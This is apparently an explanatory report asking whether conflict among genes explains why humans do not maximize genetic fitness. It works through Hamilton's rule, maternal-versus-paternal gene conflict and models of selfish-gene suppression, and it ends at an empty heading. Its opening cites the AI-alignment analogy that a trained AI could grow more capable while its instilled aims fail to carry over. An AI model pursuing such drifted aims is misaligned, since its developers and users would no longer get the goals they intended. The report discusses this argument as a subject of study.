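# Is conflict among genes large enough to explain why humans do not maximize genetic fitness?

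## Genetic fitness, conflict within the genome, and the argument about human motives

In natural selection, gene variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common in a population. This process shaped human bodies and brains, and it shaped the ancestors of humans for far longer. Yet people regularly act against the spread of their own genes by using contraception, putting off children for a career, or deciding to have none. Knowing some evolutionary theory does not seem to change this much, since biologists use contraception too.

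Some writers on artificial intelligence treat the human failure to maximize genetic fitness as a precedent, in which strong selection for one thing produced minds that want other things. Work in evolutionary biology suggests an objection, because many genes have been found that spread at the expense of other genes in the same body. If the genes inside one person do not all gain from the same behaviour, perhaps humans never had a single objective to miss. The strength of this objection depends on how large the conflict among genes is and how far humans fall short of reproducing as much as possible.

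### The analogy and the objection

Many later contributions to the debate quote a passage from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Soares writes that selection favoured apes that ate and mated, and that the apes did so because they were hungry and sex felt good. They could not have reasoned that eating leads to more copies of their genes. Humans later could, but they still did not begin to eat or have sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations of its fitness value. Soares notes that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly any of them are eager to make that replacement. In this evolution analogy, Soares argues that an AI could likewise become far more capable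 outside the situations it was trained in, while the aims its developers thought they had instilled fail to carry over.

On this view, hunger, lust and the wish for status are proxy motives, desires that led to reproduction in past environments without being desires for reproduction. *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, extends the point to the love of children. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, leaving the child's personality unchanged and making the child immune to every illness. They expect that most parents would come to welcome it, although it would end the line of their genes. Nobody can test that prediction at present, but they also note that sperm banks pay donors rather than charging them, which is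 easier to verify.

Kaj Sotala's *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023), also titled *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, breaks the analogy into three steps: evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness; humans did not end up explicitly pursuing genetic fitness; so an AI that developers optimize for some goal need not end up pursuing that goal. Sotala rejects the first step, mainly because selection favours different traits at different times. In the discussion under the post, Sotala explained that a strong form of the analogy needs evolution to have optimized for one coherent thing. Otherwise, present-day behaviour could result just as easily from evolution never having had a consistent target as from human minds departing from one.

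Conflict among genes is another reason to doubt that there was a single coherent quantity to maximize. In *Genomic Imprinting*, an interview with the website Edge, the evolutionary biologist David Haig observed that much of evolutionary biology implicitly treats the organism as a computer that maximizes fitness. Haig studies cases where this picture fails because different agents within one individual have "different fitness functions". If those cases are typical, "maximize genetic fitness" is an incomplete instruction because it doesn't specify which agent's fitness to maximize.

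### Genes and the 50:50 rule

A gene is a stretch of DNA that has some effect. In *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, Gardner and Ubeda (2017) use the word to mean one physical piece of nucleic acid in one particular body, rather than a variant that many bodies share. This distinction matters because only a physical copy can have come from a mother or a father. Genes sit on chromosomes, long DNA molecules that mostly carry hundreds or thousands of genes each. A human cell normally has 23 pairs of chromosomes. Each pair has one chromosome from the mother and one from the father. Twenty-two pairs are autosomes, which men and women both have. The other pair is the sex chromosomes, usually two Xs in women and an X and a Y in men.

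Eggs and sperm carry half of a parent's chromosomes. In meiosis, the cell division that makes them, the chromosomes in each pair first swap segments, and then one from each pair goes into each egg or sperm. Each of a parent's two copies of a gene ordinarily has an even chance of ending up in a given egg or sperm. This is Mendel's 50:50 rule, named after Gregor Mendel, who worked it out in the nineteenth century by crossing pea plants.

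The rule does a great deal to keep the genes in a body working together. *The evolutionary consequences of selfish genetic elements* (Lindholm and Price, 2016) explains the traditional view that a benefit to the individual is a benefit to all of its genes, because each has the same chance of reaching an offspring. Leaving aside effects on relatives, a gene that cannot improve this chance can gain only if the individual has more offspring, which helps every other gene in the body just as much.

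Some genes raise their chance of being inherited above one half. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) gives the share of offspring that inherit such a gene as (1 + t)/2, where t runs from 0 (a fair draw) to 1 (every offspring gets the gene). Suppose that t = 0.5, so that three-quarters of the offspring inherit the gene, but that the way it biases the draw leaves its carrier with three children instead of four. The gene then passes on an average of 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 copies, compared with 4 × 0.5 = 2 if the draw were fair and the carrier had four children. A gene on another chromosome, for which the draw is still fair, drops from an average of 2 copies to 1.5.

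So the biased gene can spread even though its carriers have fewer children. Biologists call a stretch of DNA like this a selfish genetic element because it raises its own transmission at the expense of other genes in the same body. The arithmetic also shows why selection tends to favour a suppressor, a gene elsewhere in the genome that blocks the biased gene.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

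In its simplest sense, fitness is the number of offspring that survive to breed. Sotala illustrates this with moths in a soot-blackened city. Light-coloured moths have 300 offspring each, of which 1% survive, for a fitness of 3. A gene variant that makes moths dark hides them from birds, raising survival to about 1.33% and fitness to 4. Both kinds multiply, but the dark moths multiply faster. If the two begin equally common, dark moths make up almost 90% of the population after seven generations. Natural selection is this change in relative frequency, so it can work against the light moths even while their numbers grow.

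A count of offspring is incomplete, though, because a gene can also spread when its carrier helps relatives, whose bodies may hold copies of it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how to include this in the 1960s. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) quotes his definition of inclusive fitness. It starts with the offspring an individual produces, removes the effects of help or harm from others, and adds the individual's effects on the reproduction of others, each multiplied by relatedness.

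Relatedness is how likely a gene is to have a copy in another individual, compared with a random member of the population. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (Levin and Grafen, 2019) gives a scale from 0 for a random member of the population to 1 for oneself. Relatedness to a child or a full sibling is one half. The comparison with a random member is needed because helping people at random also helps carriers of rival variants in proportion to their numbers, so the gene becomes no more common relative to its rivals.

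Under Hamilton's rule, selection makes a trait more common if rb − c > 0, where c is the fitness the actor loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Birch distinguishes the rule from inclusive fitness because the rule describes change in a population, while inclusive fitness is a property of an individual.

Gardner and Ubeda apply the rule to a father who cares for his daughter. Suppose, for example, that because of this care he has one fewer offspring and she eventually has three more. For a gene on one of his autosomes, r is 0.5, and 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so selection favours the care. If she has only 1.5 more offspring, the sum is 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25, and selection works against it.

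The second sum comes out differently for a gene on his X chromosome. A man has one X and passes it to every daughter, so r is 1, and the same act yields 1 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Selection on his X-linked genes favours the care, while selection on his autosomal genes opposes it. This is an intragenomic conflict, a state in which selection would favour genes in the same body for pushing a trait in different directions, and it arises here without any bias in the draw. Biologists say that such genes have different interests. Gardner and Ubeda defend this language as useful for prediction, while granting that nucleic acids don't literally have agendas. A gene's "interest" is shorthand for whichever effect would leave it with the most copies, weighted by relatedness as above.

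Inclusive fitness is something of an idealization even without conflict among genes. It assumes that an individual's reproduction is a sum of separate contributions, each due to one individual's behaviour. Birch concludes that this assumption is unlikely to be exactly true in real populations but is approximately true under the kind of weak selection that Hamilton thought produced complex adaptations.

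### What has to be measured

The objection from conflict needs a baseline, which is the individual optimum, the trait value that maximizes the inclusive fitness of the organism as a whole. Here, the size of the conflict means how far the genes within one body pull its traits away from this optimum.

A long list of selfish genetic elements does not show how large the effects of conflict among genes are. Scott and West give the example of the segregation distorter, a selfish element in fruit flies that spreads by disrupting the development of sperm that lack it. Changing how the fly looks or behaves would not help it spread, so it has no lasting effect on whether those traits are at their optimum. Opposed interests among genes do not show the size of the effects either. Gardner and Ubeda point out that when genes from the mother and genes from the father have different optima for a trait, averaging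 their interests gives exactly the individual optimum, though the trait may move away from it if one side's genes prevail. Because a trait can be some way from its optimum with little loss of offspring, Scott and West's model tracks both how far a trait moves and the share of offspring that the carrier loses as a result. Only the loss of offspring can be compared directly with a failure to reproduce.

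The other quantity is the fitness shortfall, the difference between the genetic fitness people achieve and what they could achieve with the options open to them. The restriction to available options is the most important part of this definition. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue between Jacob Cannell and the pseudonymous TekhneMakre, who write about AI, Cannell objects that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce at all, so failure to reproduce shows nothing special about humans. TekhneMakre replies that many people would obviously have reproduced more if they had simply been trying to.

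That is a better test than counting childless people. An infertile man who wants ten children has low fitness but perhaps no shortfall. A woman with two children may have a large shortfall or a small one, depending on how a third would have fared, how much it would have harmed the other two, and how much she helps her nieces and nephews. Cannell prefers to judge by the species, which has grown enormously in number. But growth in numbers and success in relative frequency can occur separately, as with the light-coloured moths, and the shortfall concerns what individuals do with the choices they have.

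Motives and outcomes are also easy to confuse. A motive is what a person wants, while an outcome is how many descendants the person and their relatives have. A farmer in 1700 with nine children may have come close to the greatest fitness available without ever wanting anything beyond sex, company and help with the harvest. Soares's claim is mainly about motives, since it says that humans do not "optimize mentally" for genetic fitness. Cannell's answer is largely about outcomes and what a brain can compute. Cannell argues that pursuing a rich set of proxies is the best way for a brain running on about 20 watts to achieve fitness, and that a brain that tried to calculate everything from fitness would do badly.

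Both could be right about the farmer. Contraception is a harder case for Cannell, because many people who use it knowingly choose the proxies over the outcome. The dialogue mentions exceptions, such as men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, some of whom commit serious crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepts that the most prolific donors probably do pursue genetic fitness, but thinks there are very few of them.

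### Two answers

One answer to the puzzle is that selection did not build humans to maximize any single quantity, because it acts on genes, and the value of a trait that is best for one gene may not be best for another in the same body. On this view, a person who leaves few descendants has not failed to acquire a goal that selection was instilling. Genetic conflict does occur, and Scott and West report evidence of it from simple single-celled organisms to complex animals, though they do not conclude that selection gave humans no single objective. Gardner and Ubeda list human disorders, from autism to polycystic ovarian syndrome, that researchers have suggested may derive from such conflict.

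The other answer is that conflict among genes is too small to explain why humans do not maximize genetic fitness. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament. A selfish genetic element harms most of the other genes in the body, and because those genes far outnumber it, selection on them should usually produce a suppressor. Scott and West modeled this contest mathematically and concluded that even considerable potential for conflict will often have "negligible impact at the individual level". They also note that biologists have explained a great deal about foraging, parental care and the ratio of sons to daughters by assuming that organisms behave as if maximizing their fitness. Gardner and Ubeda, who study genetic conflict, note that the ordinary autosomal genes that make up most of the genome have relatively little scope for it.

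These grounds alone do not decide between the two answers. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, and the successes of fitness maximization come from across the living world, mostly from organisms without access to contraception. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, use the term "paradox of the organism" for the fact that living things appear to function as coherent, purposeful wholes even though selfish genetic elements and cancer cells could erode them from within. A biologist could find either the coherence or the internal threat to it more surprising.

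For humans, the disagreement is partly about how many offspring are lost to conflict compared with how many people choose not to have. The direction of the effect also matters. A conflict over how much a father does for his daughter could lead him to do more or less for her, but explaining a vasectomy requires a more specific kind of conflict. Explaining small families by conflict requires identifying genes that leave more copies when their carrier has fewer children, and showing that the effects of those genes have prevailed.

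## What the genes in one body agree and disagree about

Whether a gene gains or loses when its carrier has fewer children depends on how it passes from parent to child and on who else benefits. Gardner and Ubeda's theory reduces the question to a sum. For each person an act affects, including the carrier, multiply the change in that person's reproduction by the gene's relatedness to that person. Then add up the results:

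ΔH = Σ (Δαⱼ × rⱼ)

Here ΔH is the change in the gene's inclusive fitness, Δαⱼ is the change in person j's reproduction, and rⱼ is the gene's relatedness to person j. A gene's relatedness to its own carrier is 1, so if an act lowers the carrier's reproduction by c and raises one relative's by b, the sum is rb − c, as in Hamilton's rule.

Two genes are in conflict over an act when the sum is positive for one and negative for the other. Sums that differ only in size do not create a conflict. If the sum is 2 for one gene and 0.1 for the other, selection on both genes favours the act.

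Genes can also pull a trait in opposite directions without being in conflict. Suppose people are shorter than is best for them, and a mutation spreads that makes them slightly too tall. Selection will then favour mutations elsewhere in the genome that make them a little shorter. A widely used definition from 1996 by Hurst, Atlan and Bengtsson would count this as conflict. Gardner and Ubeda reject that definition because the same height is best for all the genes involved, and selection is only correcting an overshoot. Under their own test, genes are in conflict if the trait would end up at different values depending on which gene had full control of it.

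### Origin, destination and situation

Gardner and Ubeda trace conflicts within the genome to differences in where genes came from, where they are going, or where they are now. They call these origin conflict, destination conflict and situation conflict, and illustrate each with a man's autosomal and X-linked genes.

As an example of origin conflict, suppose a man can help his mother's other children, none of whom share his father. An autosomal gene in his body has an even chance of having come from his mother. If it did, each half-sibling has an even chance of carrying a copy, but if it came from his father, none of them has one by descent. The gene's relatedness to them is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. His X-linked genes certainly came from his mother, so their relatedness to the half-siblings is 0.5.

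If he has one fewer child and the half-siblings have three more, the sum is 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25 for an autosomal gene and 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 for an X-linked one, so the two genes conflict. If the half-siblings have five more children, both kinds of gene gain, and if they have only 1.5 more, both lose. In general, a gene gains when the number of children he forgoes, divided by the number of extra children the half-siblings have, is below its relatedness. The two kinds of gene therefore conflict only when this ratio is between 0.25 and 0.5.

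The father's care for his daughter, described earlier, is an example of destination conflict. Selection on each of his genes favors the care if the ratio of cost to benefit is below that gene's relatedness to her, which is 0.5 for autosomal genes and 1 for X-linked ones. With a cost of one child and a benefit of 1.5, the ratio is about 0.67, so selection favors the care for X-linked genes but not for autosomal ones. Care for sons divides the genes differently, because a son never inherits his father's X-linked genes and always inherits his Y-linked ones.

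Situation conflict can occur even when no relative is affected. Suppose an ornament attracts predators, which lowers its bearer's fitness by c in either sex, but also brings males extra matings that raise their fitness by b. If a gene has the same effect on the ornament in both sexes, selection on it depends on the average result over all the bodies that carry it. Autosomal genes are in males half the time, so they gain if b/2 − c is positive. X-linked genes are in males only a third of the time, because females have two X chromosomes and males have one, so they gain if b/3 − c is positive. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, the results are 0.1 and about −0.07, so this time the autosomal genes gain from the ornament and the X-linked genes lose.

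| What a male does | Autosomal genes gain if c/b is below | X-linked genes gain if c/b is below | Range of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps maternal half-siblings | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Cares for daughters | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Grows a costly ornament | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.5 |

Outside these ranges, the two kinds of gene agree.

Even a real difference in interests may not change what evolves. Hitchcock and Gardner (2020), in *A gene's-eye view of sexual antagonism*, distinguish a gene's "agenda", the relative weight of its effects in each sex, from its "power", the size of the effects it can have. Suppose a variant raises male fitness by 3% and lowers female fitness by 2% when a female has two copies. If one copy has half the effect of two, a single X-linked copy lowers a female's fitness by 1%, while a male's only copy has the full 3% effect. Effects in females count double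 on the X chromosome, so the comparison is 3 against 2 × 1, and the variant spreads. On an autosome, one copy has half the full effect in either sex, so the comparison is 1.5 against 1, and the variant also spreads. The condition for spreading is the same on both chromosomes in this case because the X-linked gene's smaller effect in females, relative to males, cancels the double weight on that effect. When one copy has more or less than half the effect of two, the conditions can differ, and Hitchcock and Gardner cite evidence from humans, aphids and stalk-eyed flies of X chromosomes that favour males.

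Another situation conflict involves greenbeard genes, which give their carriers a recognizable marker, such as a green beard, and make them help others who have it. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, considers carriers who help fellow carriers otherwise unrelated to them. Relatedness is then 1 at the greenbeard gene and zero at genes not linked to it. Helping makes the helper's unlinked genes less likely to be passed on, with no benefit to them in return. Grafen does not expect elaborate adaptations to evolve in support of a greenbeard gene, since building them takes many genes. Having people match on more genes does little to change this. In a typical case, relatedness falls from 1 when they match on one gene to about 0.1 at each gene when they match on a combined score from ten.

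### Conflict between bodies

Parents and children can also have opposed evolutionary interests, as can mates, but their genes are in different bodies. *Troubled sleep*, a paper on why infants wake at night, explains the biologist Robert Trivers's model of parent–offspring conflict. Extra care benefits the current child by B and harms the mother's other children by C. A gene in the mother has an even chance of being in each child, so it gains if B is greater than C. A gene in the current child is certain to be in the child who benefits but has only a chance r of being in a sibling, so it gains if B is greater than rC.

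For full siblings, r is 0.5, so if another month of breastfeeding has a benefit of 0.3 and a cost of 0.4, genes in the mother lose from it and genes in the child gain. Within each body, however, the ordinary autosomal genes all gain or lose together, so Gardner and Ubeda do not count this as intragenomic conflict.

The conflict can still be physically intense. The fetus and placenta release large amounts of growth-promoting hormones into the mother's blood, but these have very little effect, apparently because her tissues counteract them. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* recounts Haig's interpretation that this is a by-product of conflict over how much the mother gives the fetus.

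A conflict between bodies can lead to one within a body if relatedness depends on which parent a gene came from. Suppose that none of the mother's other children share this child's father, and that extra care has a benefit of 0.1 to the child and a cost of 0.4 to the other children. For the child's genes from the mother, relatedness to those children (r) is 0.5, so the genes lose from the extra care, since 0.1 is less than 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For the genes from the father, r is zero, so they gain from any benefit to the child. The child's maternal and paternal genes therefore conflict over how much care to demand.

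The same distinction applies to mates. *Sexual selection modulates genetic conflicts and patterns of genomic imprinting* models males that harm the females they compete over. If males and females are equally likely to leave the group where they were born, a male's maternal and paternal genes are equally related to his neighbours, so there is no intragenomic conflict over how much harm he does. If males leave more often, his maternal genes are more closely related to the neighbours and gain from less harm. If females leave more often, his paternal genes are the more closely related ones and gain from less harm.

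A single gene can also help males and hurt females. Gardner and Ubeda describe this as a tension between one gene's effects, and *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (Rautiala and Gardner, 2023) suggests calling it a trade-off. It becomes intragenomic conflict only if selection on two genes in the same body favors different balances between the benefit to males and the harm to females, as with the ornament.

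### Maternal and paternal genes

Most human genes are autosomal and work the same way whichever parent they came from. Grafen gives relatednesses for these genes and for imprinted genes, whose activity depends on which parent they came from. For a half-sibling on the mother's side, relatedness is 0.5 for a gene known to come from the mother, 0 for one known to come from the father, and 0.25 for one whose effect does not depend on the parent of origin. The last figure is the average of the other two, as it is for cousins, parents and full siblings.

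Inclusive fitness effects are sums weighted by relatedness, so they average in the same way. For the man whose half-siblings have three more children because he has one fewer, maternal genes gain 0.5 and paternal genes lose 1. The average is −0.25, the same as the result for an autosomal gene of unknown origin. This is why biologists use genes of unknown origin to represent the individual. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare*, for example, compares the levels of belligerence and bravery that would be best for a young man's maternal genes, his paternal genes and his genes of unknown origin.

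An individual's gains and losses are the exact average of those for its maternal and paternal genes, but its preferred trait value may not be the average of theirs. Suppose a person spends z on help that gives maternal half-siblings a benefit of 8√z. The best amount is 4 for maternal genes, zero for paternal genes and 1 for the individual, which is between the two extremes but below their midpoint of 2. *Intragroup and intragenomic conflict over chemical defense against predators* derives the same order for how much an animal should invest in tasting bad when this protects its maternal siblings. The best level for maternal genes is at or above the individual optimum, and the best level for paternal genes is at or below it.

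However, selection need not produce the average. Gardner and Ubeda note that even if neither side prevails, conflict between several imprinted genes can escalate and harm the whole body.

A trait may even leave the range between the two optima. Rautiala and Gardner adapt a model by the biologist R. A. Fisher in which mutations change a trait at random and spread if they bring it closer to an optimum. Their version has two optima, each of which governs some of the mutations. If the optima are at 0 and 1 and the trait starts at 0.5, a mutation governed by the optimum at 1 can spread by moving the trait anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, since all those values are closer to 1. From 1.5, a mutation governed by the optimum at 0 can take the trait as far as −1.5, and the next one governed by the optimum at 1 can take it as far as 3.5.

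If all mutations are equally likely, the next successful one is at least as likely to land outside the range between the optima as inside it. If the two sides also have equal power, both would do better on average if the trait stayed at the midpoint. Evolution does not keep it there, because either side would be worse off at the next step if it gave way. The result depends heavily on large mutations being as common as small ones, since a trait that changed only in steps much smaller than the gap between the optima could not jump across the range.

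In the same model, conflict over one trait can keep other traits from their optima, even if those optima are the same for all the genes in a body. A mutation that spreads for its effect on the contested trait may alter the others as well. If each mutation affects only one trait, the uncontested traits reach their optima. The damage grows with the distance between the optima of the contested trait.

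### What the case for the individual optimum assumes

Grafen set out to prove a precise version of the common assumption that natural selection produces individuals that act as if they were maximizing their inclusive fitness. The proof starts from the Price equation, named after George Price, which divides the change in how common a gene variant is into two parts:

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

For each individual, w is the number of its eggs or sperm that end up in offspring, and p is the fraction of its copies of a gene that are a given variant. On the right, Δp is the variant's share of those eggs or sperm minus its share in the parent. A bar and E both mean an average over the population. The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive if individuals with more of the variant have more offspring. E(wΔp) measures whether the variant is overrepresented in those eggs or sperm compared with the parent.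 Under Mendel's 50:50 rule, this term is zero on average, so a variant becomes more common only if its carriers have more offspring.

A selfish genetic element breaks this link. Suppose half of a population carries one copy of the biased variant from the earlier example, which reaches three-quarters of its carriers' offspring but leaves each carrier with three children instead of four. The covariance is −0.125 because carriers have fewer children, and the other term is 0.375 because of the biased draw, which biologists call transmission distortion. Dividing their sum, 0.25, by the average of 3.5 children gives a rise of about 0.07, from 25% of gene copies to about 32%. With a fair draw and the same numbers of children, the variant would fall to about 21%.

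Fair inheritance is therefore essential to Grafen's argument. When it holds, gene frequencies change toward greater inclusive fitness, and if no available mutation could spread, every individual is already doing as well as its options allow. But the average number of offspring need not rise over time. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, also separates the problem an organism faces from the question of whether a population ever solves it. A population cannot solve it, for example, when the fittest individuals have two different variants of a gene, because some of their children will inherit two copies of the same variant.

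The 2006 proof also assumes that the effects different people have on one person's reproduction add together, which Grafen says is generally unrealistic, and that the value of a behaviour does not depend on how common it is.

The proof also covers only one "p-family" at a time, which is Grafen's term for a set of genes with the same pattern of inheritance and the same relatednesses. One human body contains several p-families. When their interests conflict, Grafen expects the body to act largely in the interests of the autosomal genes, because "there are so many more of them". This applies Leigh's parliament argument to whole families of genes. The argument is reasonable, but it has not been proved, unlike the result for a single family.

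*The gene's-eye view, major transitions and the formal darwinism project* (2014) recommends treating genes as the maximizers, because individuals have a definable fitness only to the extent that their genes' interests coincide. In *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), a reply to commentaries, Grafen admitted to some overselling and left open whether the largest group of genes with shared interests would break up if imprinting reflected several generations of ancestry.

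### A child not had

Gardner and Ubeda give no worked example of a person who has one fewer child without any relative benefiting. The figures below for that case were calculated for this report, using the same rules of inheritance as Grafen. Under these rules, a man's sons and daughters both count for his autosomal genes, only daughters count for his X-linked genes, only sons count for his Y-linked genes, and no children count for his mitochondrial genes. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers.

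Each entry is the average number of copies that one gene fails to pass on.

| Gene | Man forgoes a daughter | Man forgoes a son | Man, average | Woman forgoes a daughter | Woman forgoes a son | Woman, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autosomal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X-linked | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y-linked | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | no Y | no Y | no Y |
| Mitochondrial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

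All of a woman's genes lose on average from the act, and so do all of a man's except his mitochondrial genes, which neither gain nor lose because he does not pass them on. Since no gene gains, the genes are not in conflict over the act by Gardner and Ubeda's test.

The halves in the table arise because people in a population of constant size have two children on average, so a gene must pass on half a copy per child to stay equally common. A woman's mitochondrial genes also lose half a copy on average, counting only copies that can reach grandchildren. The loss would be larger if copies in sons counted, but sons do not pass these genes on.

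A man passes his X-linked genes only to his daughters and his Y-linked genes only to his sons. Having no sons would therefore not harm his X-linked genes, and it would benefit them if he had more daughters as a result. But because this conflict is over the sex of his children, it does not make having no children advantageous to either group of genes.

The genes in one body can still disagree about acts that benefit relatives. Suppose a person has one fewer child so that a full brother or sister can have more. The next table, also calculated for this report, uses Grafen's figures for relatedness between siblings to show how many extra nieces and nephews would exactly make up for the lost child. It assumes that sons and daughters are equally likely.

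| Gene | Man helps sister | Man helps brother | Woman helps sister | Woman helps brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autosomal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X-linked | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Y-linked | never | 1 | no Y | no Y |
| Mitochondrial | any gain is enough | no effect | 1 | never |

A woman's X-linked genes gain more easily from help she gives to a sister than to a brother. Full sisters inherit the same X chromosome from their father and have an even chance of sharing any given gene on the X from their mother, so their average relatedness for X-linked genes is 0.75. A brother gets no X from his father, so her average relatedness to him is only 0.25.

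Suppose a woman forgoes a child and her sister has 1.5 more. The woman's X-linked and mitochondrial genes gain, while her autosomal genes lose. All three kinds of genes gain if the sister has three more children, and all three lose if she has less than one more.

Imprinted genes would add a further difference when a person helps half-siblings. Suppose the half-siblings share only a mother with the helper, who has one fewer child as a result of helping. For an autosomal gene the helper inherited from the mother, two extra children born to the half-siblings would make up for the loss, while no number would do so for a gene from the father. For an autosomal gene of unknown parental origin, it would take four.

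The genes in one body therefore differ in which relatives' extra children can make up for a child forgone, and in how many extra children that takes. Only the genes in a man's mitochondria can gain when a sibling has less than one extra child for each child he forgoes, and only if the sibling is a sister.

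## Models and laboratory crosses on how selfish genes are suppressed

Grafen expected the body to act mainly in the interests of its autosomal genes because there are so many of them. But this majority can stop a selfish genetic element only if a mutation elsewhere in the genome blocks the element and then spreads. Leigh's parliament argument is that this will usually happen. Scott and West trace the metaphor to Leigh's 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*.

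Leigh called the genes that gain from a selfish element the cabal, and the rest of the genome the commonwealth. The commonwealth is larger, so it has more places where a suppressing mutation can occur. Leigh also gave a model in which selection favours a suppressor of a gene that distorts the ratio of sons to daughters.

The argument could still fail if suppression loses more offspring than it saves, or if it evolves so late that selfish elements do harm for most of a species' history. It could also fail if selfish elements evolve towards a level of harm just low enough to avoid suppression. Scott and West built their 2019 models to check these possibilities.

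### When a distorter spreads and when its suppressor does

The models concern what Scott and West call a trait distorter, an element that raises its own transmission by changing some trait of its carrier. The distorter moves the trait a distance k from the individual optimum. A larger k increases the transmission bias, t, but also the share of offspring that the carrier loses, c.

As before, a carrier with one copy passes it to (1 + t)/2 of its offspring, but it has only 1 − c times as many offspring as other individuals. With a fair draw and no cost, half of the offspring would inherit the copy. The distorter therefore spreads if (1 + t)(1 − c) is greater than 1, which is the same as

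t(1 − c) > c

The left side is what the distorter gains from the biased draw, and the right side is what it loses because its carrier has fewer offspring.

In this model, the distorter keeps spreading until no other version of the gene remains. Everyone then has two copies of it, so neither copy can be passed on more often than the other. The population still has fewer offspring than it would without the distorter, but no gene benefits any longer.

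A mutation on another chromosome might block the distorter and return the trait to its optimum. This suppressor also reduces its carrier's number of offspring, by a fraction s, perhaps because it takes energy or sometimes silences the wrong gene. When everyone has the distorter, individuals without the suppressor have 1 − c times the normal number of offspring, and those with it have 1 − s times. The suppressor therefore spreads if s is less than c. While it is rare, its frequency is multiplied by (1 − s)/(1 − c) each generation.

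As the suppressor spreads, selection turns against the distorter. In a body with the suppressor, the distorter no longer benefits from biased transmission but still triggers suppression, which lowers fitness, so it does worse than an ordinary version of the gene. The distorter disappears, and the suppressor then no longer lowers fitness, because it acts only when the distorter is present. If the suppressor is instead always active, every individual ends up with it, and the distorter can remain in the population without any effect.

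In one of Scott and West's examples, t = k, c = k/2 and s = 0.1. Their formulas give the following results for distorters of different strengths.

| Strength of distorter (k) | Offspring that inherit it from a carrier with one copy | Offspring the carrier loses | Change per generation in the distorter while it is rare | Change per generation in a rare suppressor once everyone has the distorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
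| 0.1 | 55% | 5% | +4.5% | −5% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 15% | +10.5% | +6% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 30% | +12% | +29% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 45% | +4.5% | +64% |

The threshold is at k = 0.2, where the distorter does exactly as much harm as suppressing it. The weakest distorter in the table is below the threshold, so it stays in the population permanently and reduces everyone's offspring by 5%. The other three do enough harm for suppressors to spread, which leads to the distorter's removal, and this happens faster the more harm the distorter does. A rare suppressor takes about 40 generations to become ten times as common when k is 0.3, but only about nine when k is 0.6. However, Scott and West found that stronger distorters can take longer to disappear than weaker ones if their harm barely increases beyond the threshold while their transmission advantage keeps growing.

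In the model, distorters tend to evolve past the threshold at which suppressors spread. Suppose everyone has a distorter of strength k, and a version with slightly greater strength, k + d, appears. The increase adds d to the transmission bias, which applies to the 1 − k/2 offspring that the carrier still has, but it also reduces the number of offspring by another d/2. The stronger version gains as long as 1 − k/2 is more than one half, so selection favours ever stronger versions up to k = 1, where a single copy would reach all of its carrier's offspring and halve their number. But the distorter passes the threshold at 0.2 long before that, and suppressors start to spread. In simulated populations of 2,000 individuals, where the strength of both genes could evolve, both increased at first and then the distorter vanished.

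This result depends on Scott and West's assumption that a suppressor works equally well against a stronger version of the same distorter, because the two have similar DNA sequences. A mutation that both strengthened the distorter and let it escape the suppressor would restart the conflict.

Scott and West found the same pattern in three more specific models: an X-linked gene that biases the sex ratio, an imprinted gene that makes its carrier help relatives, and a mobile bacterial gene for a substance that neighbouring cells share. They say they started with the sex ratio alone and wrote the general model only after these very different cases gave such similar results.

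### How long a suppressor takes to arise

So far the models assume that a suppressing mutation turns up soon after it is needed. Scott and West then dropped this assumption and let new distorters and suppressors arise at random places in the genome over evolutionary time. If the cabal makes up a fraction θ of all genes, the average distortion of the trait is approximately

k × θ/(1 − θ) × (rate of new distorters per gene)/(rate of new suppressors per gene)

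Neither the size of the genome nor the overall mutation rate appears in the formula, because increasing either one produces more of both kinds of mutation. The result depends on the cabal's share of the genome. For a bias towards daughters in humans, Scott and West count a woman's X-linked genes and the genes outside the cell nucleus as the cabal, and estimate that they make up about 4% of the genome.

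With a cabal of that size, equal rates per gene and a distorter of strength 0.6, the average distortion is 0.025, which means the distorter is active about 4% of the time. It reduces the number of offspring by 30% while it is active, so the average loss over evolutionary history is a little more than 1%.

That low average can include long episodes of harm. In an example with illustrative rates, Scott and West calculate that a 4% cabal would produce a new distorter every 2.5 million generations, and that the suppressor would follow about 104,000 generations later. A low average therefore does not rule out harm in a particular species at a particular time.

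The result also depends on suppressors being about as easy to evolve as distorters. If suppressors arose at a tenth of the rate per gene, the distorter in this example would be active about 42% of the time, and the average loss would rise to 12.5%. Estimating how easily suppressors arise requires molecular genetics rather than population models, and one well-studied case in flies suggests that they arise fairly easily.

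### A fly distorter and its suppressor

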